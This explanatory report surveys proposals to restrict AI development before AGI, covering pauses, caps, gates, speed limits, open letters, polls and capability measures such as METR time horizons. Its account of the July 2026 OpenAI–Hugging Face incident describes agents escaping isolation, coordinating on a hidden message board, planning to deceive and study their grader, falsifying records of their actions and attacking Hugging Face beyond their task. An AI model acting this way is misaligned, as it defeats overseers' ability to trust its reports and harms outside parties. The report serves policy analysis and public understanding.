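# Calls to restrict AI development before AGI: proposals, thresholds and feasibility

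## What would be restricted, and why act before AGI exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, governments and company heads have proposed limits on AI development that would apply before anyone builds one or the other. The proposals range from an international halt to a two-week wait before a company may use its newest model for research. Two were published on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked for limits on superintelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

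### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains that training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's score on some task. Even the developers largely cannot read the finished weights, so they have to train a new model and then test it to find out what it can do.

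Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of data, then use post-training to shape its skills and behaviour. The model can also solve harder problems if it uses more computation on intermediate steps before answering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. A rule that counts only pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

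Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb, the total FLOP for pretraining is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model that has a trillion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip makers instead quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. A ceiling on total FLOP limits how much computation goes into making a model, while a ceiling on FLOP per second limits how fast anyone can run the model.

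### What the terms mean

Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He prefers this to the common definition, "human-level AI", which he says does not specify which humans or which abilities. A chess program is highly skilled but not general, while a chatbot that needs constant supervision may be general but lacks autonomy. Superintelligence, on Aguirre's account, could run hundreds of times faster than people and outperform whole companies or nations.

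Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could redesign itself and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Writers use the term in both a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human work, and adds that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026) used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI. Proposals to restrict "full" self-improvement use the strict sense.

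### Four forms of restriction

- A halt stops development beyond a set level, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. An open letter of 2023 asked for one of six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- A fixed cap sets a ceiling and leaves everything below it free. Aguirre wants hard limits on computation, for training and for operation, in law and in the chips themselves.
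- A gate opens when a developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI proposes a series of them, one at each new threshold of capability.
- A speed limit lets development continue but makes it take longer. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

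These forms differ when safety work goes badly, because a cap stays in place, whereas a gate stays shut only if someone competent decides when to open it. Altman and Brockman did not say who would decide. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

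A speed limit has the opposite weakness, since it expires whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime. Anthropic's limit is also narrow. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) covers only the new model and only research meant to raise the capabilities of later ones. Older models can continue that research, and the new one can be used for safety work immediately. Häggström, who wants a halt, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and says that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not help much: "You need to stop the car!" Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

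### Where a restriction applies, and whom it binds

A model exists inside a company before the public sees it, so a rule can apply to training, internal use or release. Anthropic has restricted training by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons in Amodei's announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), are better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. The delay is a short halt that also works somewhat like a gate, since the company had first decided that the next generation required a higher standard. The 14-day wait restricts internal use. For release, Amodei proposed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block a model that outside testers find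 unacceptably dangerous, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

Restricting only public release would leave developers free to use their models internally. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because, Scientific American reported, it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own researchers were already using the model. When the company polled 130 of them in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, a figure Anthropic thinks is somewhat high. A ban on public release would have protected outsiders from misuse of Mythos, but it would not have slowed work on the model's successors.

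Any of these measures can be required by law or adopted voluntarily. A law binds every company it covers, while a voluntary standard binds only those that accept it, for as long as they choose. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Legal and voluntary measures can differ greatly in strictness. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has imposed 14 days on itself. Competition explains part of that gap. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and it argues for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

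### The case for acting in advance

The argument has five premises, some stronger than others, and concludes that limits must be in force before the capability they are meant to govern appears.

1. Some of the harm may be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Aguirre thinks superhuman AI would lead there by its nature, because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. OpenAI has voiced a related worry, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes: even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This premise is disputed. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not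 pose such a risk, and Amodei holds that careful choices can make it very small.

2. A system may be dangerous inside the company, before release. OpenAI's September pause followed the escape of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) from the sealed environment in which it was training. Amodei's essay of the same month dwells on what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The escape is a fact and the takeover a forecast, so the dispute here is about scale.

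3. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. A model's weights are a file. After a developer publishes them, or a thief takes them, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. The mechanics are not in dispute. What to do about them is, since Bengio and colleagues also credit openly published weights with significant benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. A model that stays on its developer's own servers is a different case, because the developer can still withdraw it.

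4. Law is slower than development. Congress can take several years to act, Amodei observes, and four years were enough for models that could hardly produce one working line of software to become the main programmers at the big AI companies. Few would quarrel with the comparison, but it does not settle when to legislate. Lawmakers who act before a danger has taken shape may burden companies and still miss it, and Amodei thinks that risk was high in 2023 and 2024.

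5. AI may speed up its own development. If so, the time left for everything else shrinks, and here the disagreement is widest.

Campaigners tend to give too little weight to the drawbacks of acting too early. Amodei says a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models then were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying. Others doubt that AI needs special treatment at all. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the view that AI is a "normal technology", which spreads slowly enough for people to adapt and for conventional policy to work. People who hold this view can accept that Congress is slow and still see no need to act ahead of the evidence.

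Fast self-improvement by AI would overturn the "normal technology" view, and the most detailed evidence for it comes from Anthropic. In March 2024, the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one of the company's standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another experiment, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. However, people had chosen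 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

It is unclear how well AI models can choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Progress is also subject to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and a shortage of chips or electricity could have the same effect. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, sees the big companies jumping on a "hype train", and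 Anthropic published its findings days after filing to sell shares to the public.

Commercial interest is a reason to check the numbers carefully but not to dismiss them, and people at competing companies interpret the trend similarly. In Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that models would soon improve themselves without human intervention, and that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily. The claim that AI speeds up AI research now looks well supported, though it is still a prediction that AI will soon do so without people. The case for acting early needs only the weaker claim, provided the speed-up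 is large.

### Why the target moved from AGI to superintelligence

In March 2025, Aguirre proposed blocking the development of both AGI and superintelligence. Many recent calls for restrictions leave out AGI. OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the speed limits in Amodei's outline are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

One reason to act before AGI is that AGI has become a poor threshold for rules. Models now surpass experts at some tasks and lag behind them on others, so whether AGI is years away or already here depends on the definition. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the Turing test, for decades the popular milestone for machine intelligence, "went whooshing by" without much change in daily life. A rule about self-improvement is easier to write, because an inspector can ask which model is doing a company's research and how long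 ago it finished training without first deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. Self-improvement is also the process most likely to leave regulators without the time they need.

The companies also have an interest in the change. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and a limit on superintelligence would allow that for some time, quite possibly past AGI. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* already called for strong public oversight of only the most powerful systems. Aguirre's argument implies that such a limit would come too late, because he thinks the danger begins once a system combines human-level autonomy, generality and intelligence.

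## Who has called for restrictions, and how have the demands changed since 2023?

In 2023 most people calling for limits on AI worked outside the companies that would be restricted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that company co-founders and chief scientists were now taking up a cause once associated with sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres. These insiders' demands are in some ways milder than the original ones.

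### Three texts from the spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and that Aguirre now directs, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", the letter said, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

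The signatories gave two reasons: AI was starting to compete with people at general tasks, and the labs were in an "out-of-control race". OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computation used to create them grew. The signatories cited this statement and said that point had come.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause when it was released, and the total later reached 31,810. The institute promoted the letter with the names of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. No leading lab paused. The letter's threshold was also unclear. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*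 (2023) refers to models "larger" than GPT-4. A larger model is not necessarily more powerful, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so another lab could not have known for certain whether its own model crossed the threshold.

Two months later Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or computation would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. Projects below that threshold would need no licence or audit. Companies could begin applying such requirements voluntarily, and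 individual countries could then adopt them.

The same text proposes an early version of pacing, in which leading developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by the new authority. Altman and his co-authors rejected an outright stop. They argued that because the benefits were so large, the cost of building such systems was falling and the number of builders was rising, stopping them would take something like global surveillance, and "even that isn't guaranteed to work".

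On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. As quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who lead companies racing to develop AI, also signed, as CIO Dive reported. The statement contains no demand, which is probably why all of them could sign it.

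### 2025: red lines and a prohibition

The next large campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It called on governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign uses "red line" to mean a flat prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Scientists from several countries had made a similar request in March 2024, which AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024) summarises as a call for domestic regulation and international collaboration.

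More than 300 prominent people signed the 2025 call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. The organisers gave examples of limits, such as keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons away from AI and forbidding the uncontrolled release of hacking agents. But they endorsed none of them and left the hardest part, defining the limits, to scientists and diplomats. Many of the examples concern what people do with AI, so a government could accept them all and still allow AGI. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the call sought.

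FLI's second letter, the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the target as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives FLI's own, lower threshold of AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. That is much closer to AGI, so a ban based on it would take effect sooner.

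The signatories come from across American politics and include Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted over 50,000 signatures within weeks. FLI's website now shows 134,015.

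The signatories did not all read the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows that reading because it does not specify when "development of superintelligence" begins, so a company that has made superintelligence its stated goal might already be in breach or might have years of lawful work ahead. The statement also names no one to judge whether scientists agree or to enforce the ban in the meantime. Other researchers have since drafted treaties to fill those gaps.

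### Why 2026 was different

Company insiders joined the argument because AI-assisted research had made progress faster, a speedup Amodei dated to "roughly this summer", and because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on such tasks, some running on its new model GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight in the test.

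Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI later gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they looked for a way to deceive the program.

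One agent coordinated the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked their own scores to run experiments that would help the others. Some studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. On 11 July the agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 700 agents took part, even though their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

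As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, and the flags they already had would have passed.

Accounts of why the agents broke in differ. Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), reported in July that they did it to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that the main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. Their version is more troubling for anyone who relies on supervision, since it describes agents studying their overseer to fool it. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's tests.

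The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also admit that their wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting. The count of messages comes from a direct copy of the board and is more reliable than the findings about motive, which depend on interpreting a sample of transcripts.

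One of the three, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. That view supports the case for pacing because it implies that companies need time to research how models behave, as well as stronger containment.

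### The employees' statement

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It does not mention the attack. Its stated reason for concern is that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

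The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it. Deseret News (2026) lost this distinction when it summarised the request as slowing development until humans ensure that they can control the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support it.

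The statement's site listed 1,171 signatories at first and 1,376 by mid-August, when at least a quarter were anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that compared the early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The seniority of some signatories partly made up for this small share of staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

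Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need" for pacing with White House officials.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the text was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. If they were this divided over the safety of a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that "security measures" would work against machines that improve themselves. Thezvi replied that the text was deliberately vague so that people with very different estimates of the danger could make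 the same request. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed but added that the labs should start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Others soon asked for more. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei set out his own pacing plan the same month. Team Human, an autumn campaign led by YouTube creators and supported by the Center for AI Safety, calls in *#TeamHuman* for a global slowdown through international agreements, with tracking of specialised chips and a watchdog like the IAEA. This is close to what OpenAI proposed in 2023. In late November, after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race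 Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more AI engineers and scientists had to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

### The texts side by side

Only the first of the six texts would have required a company to stop work on a particular date.

| Text | What it would limit | For how long | What lifts the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the pause, by which time safety protocols should exist | The labs, or governments if the labs fail |
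| OpenAI, May 2023 | Projects above a threshold of capability or computation; perhaps also yearly growth in capability | Indefinitely | No general end; each project must meet safety standards | An international agency |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | – | – | – |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours for governments to choose | Permanently | Nothing | Governments, by a mechanism they have yet to design |
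| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | No one named |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks tools for slowing automated AI development | Left open | Left open | No one named; the US government would support work on the tools |

### What the public wants

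Campaigners say voters support restrictions on AI more than their governments do. Polls by organisations not campaigning on the issue find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that even younger adults took a mostly negative view of the pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share saying AI was moving too fast barely changed after the July incident, which fell between the two polls,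 although the difference in answer options could hide a modest shift.

Concern crosses party lines. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. In March, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", up from 69% a year earlier.

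CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Team Human cites a poll from the same month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 68% backed both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Both results can be right, because a ban on superintelligence would not affect today's products, and people may well support it while opposing a general stop.

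FLI commissioned a poll to accompany the superintelligence statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The poll found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim, because the 95% includes people who were unsure and people who want regulation but don't object to building superintelligence.

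President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few respondents thought either party would do better.

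## Can anyone tell when AGI-level capability is near?

A ban on superintelligence, or restrictions that apply at each new capability threshold, can work only if someone can tell when a model is approaching the limit. Researchers have tried scoring models against people across many abilities, measuring how long a task a model can complete, and estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody designed these methods to trigger legal restrictions, and they work worst on the newest models.

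### Scoring models against people

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they can match or beat: 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and 100% for "superhuman". The lowest level, "emerging", means roughly equal to an unskilled person, and the paper placed ChatGPT there. It rates autonomy separately, since a very capable system may still work only under supervision. The levels gave the field a shared vocabulary, but the paper did not include a test for assigning them. It left the choice of tasks to others, and that choice can change a model's level.

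*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a test for AGI, which it defines as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the paper calls the best-validated model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 for reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so GPT-5's score is a poor guide to the best systems of December 2026.

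*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to giving each ability equal weight in the total score. An AI that scored 90% for processing speed and 0% for memory storage would still earn nine points for speed, although a system that retains nothing between sessions is hardly general. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI, and its 30-point gain over GPT-4 can't be used to predict how long the remaining 43 points will take.

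The score also leaves out some of what worries regulators. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates rival definitions of AGI, credits this one for fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. But the definition does not require a model to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and it excludes the ability to act independently, which Aguirre considers essential to AGI. A regulator who relied on the score could miss a system that is very good at hacking but scores lower because it processes audio poorly.

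### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, two of whose staff helped investigate the July incident at OpenAI, asks a narrower question. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours make it a four-hour task. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses estimates.
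2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One can write it as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply the chance falls.
4. The horizon is h, the length at which p is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon will complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

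The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

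The human baseline is also lower than it looks. METR's tasks need no background knowledge, so it compares models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or recent hire. The tasks have clear success criteria, which most jobs lack. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, the agents scored substantially lower.

### From 16 hours to a working month

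If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 105 days, it would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, after log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That would take about 355 days, so a model with a month-long horizon would arrive in spring 2027.

Both inputs are uncertain. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be well above 16 hours. The doubling time of 105 days is shorter than METR's own estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which are about 131 days since 2023 and 197 days since 2019. A later fit, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives 129 days with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, so 105 days is near the fast end of that range.

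Even a model within the measurable range is hard to measure precisely. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The last two rows of the table start from the ends of that interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 167 hours | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
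| 16 hours, April 2026 | 105 days | 3.4 | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 129 days | 3.4 | June 2027 |
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 197 days | 3.4 | Early 2028 |
| 5.3 hours, February 2026 | 129 days | 5.0 | November 2027 |
| 66 hours, February 2026 | 129 days | 1.3 | Summer 2026 |

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than one doubling. METR also excludes failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

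None of this is a forecast of AGI. The calculation above assumes a constant doubling time and applies only to software tasks that a computer can mark. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They also say people disagree strongly about whether the horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the argument that it should: a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months.

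METR has since tried to widen the test by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did badly on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

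Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend badly overstates what models do at work. Naam compared the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. At 80% reliability, the horizon predicted from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on another index into METR horizons and staff may give agents impossible tasks, but the resulting errors would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap.

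### Measuring AI's part in AI research

For a rule about self-improvement, AI's general ability matters less than how much of the research it is doing. The easiest thing for companies to measure is activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Activity is a weak guide to progress because cheap agents also take on work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

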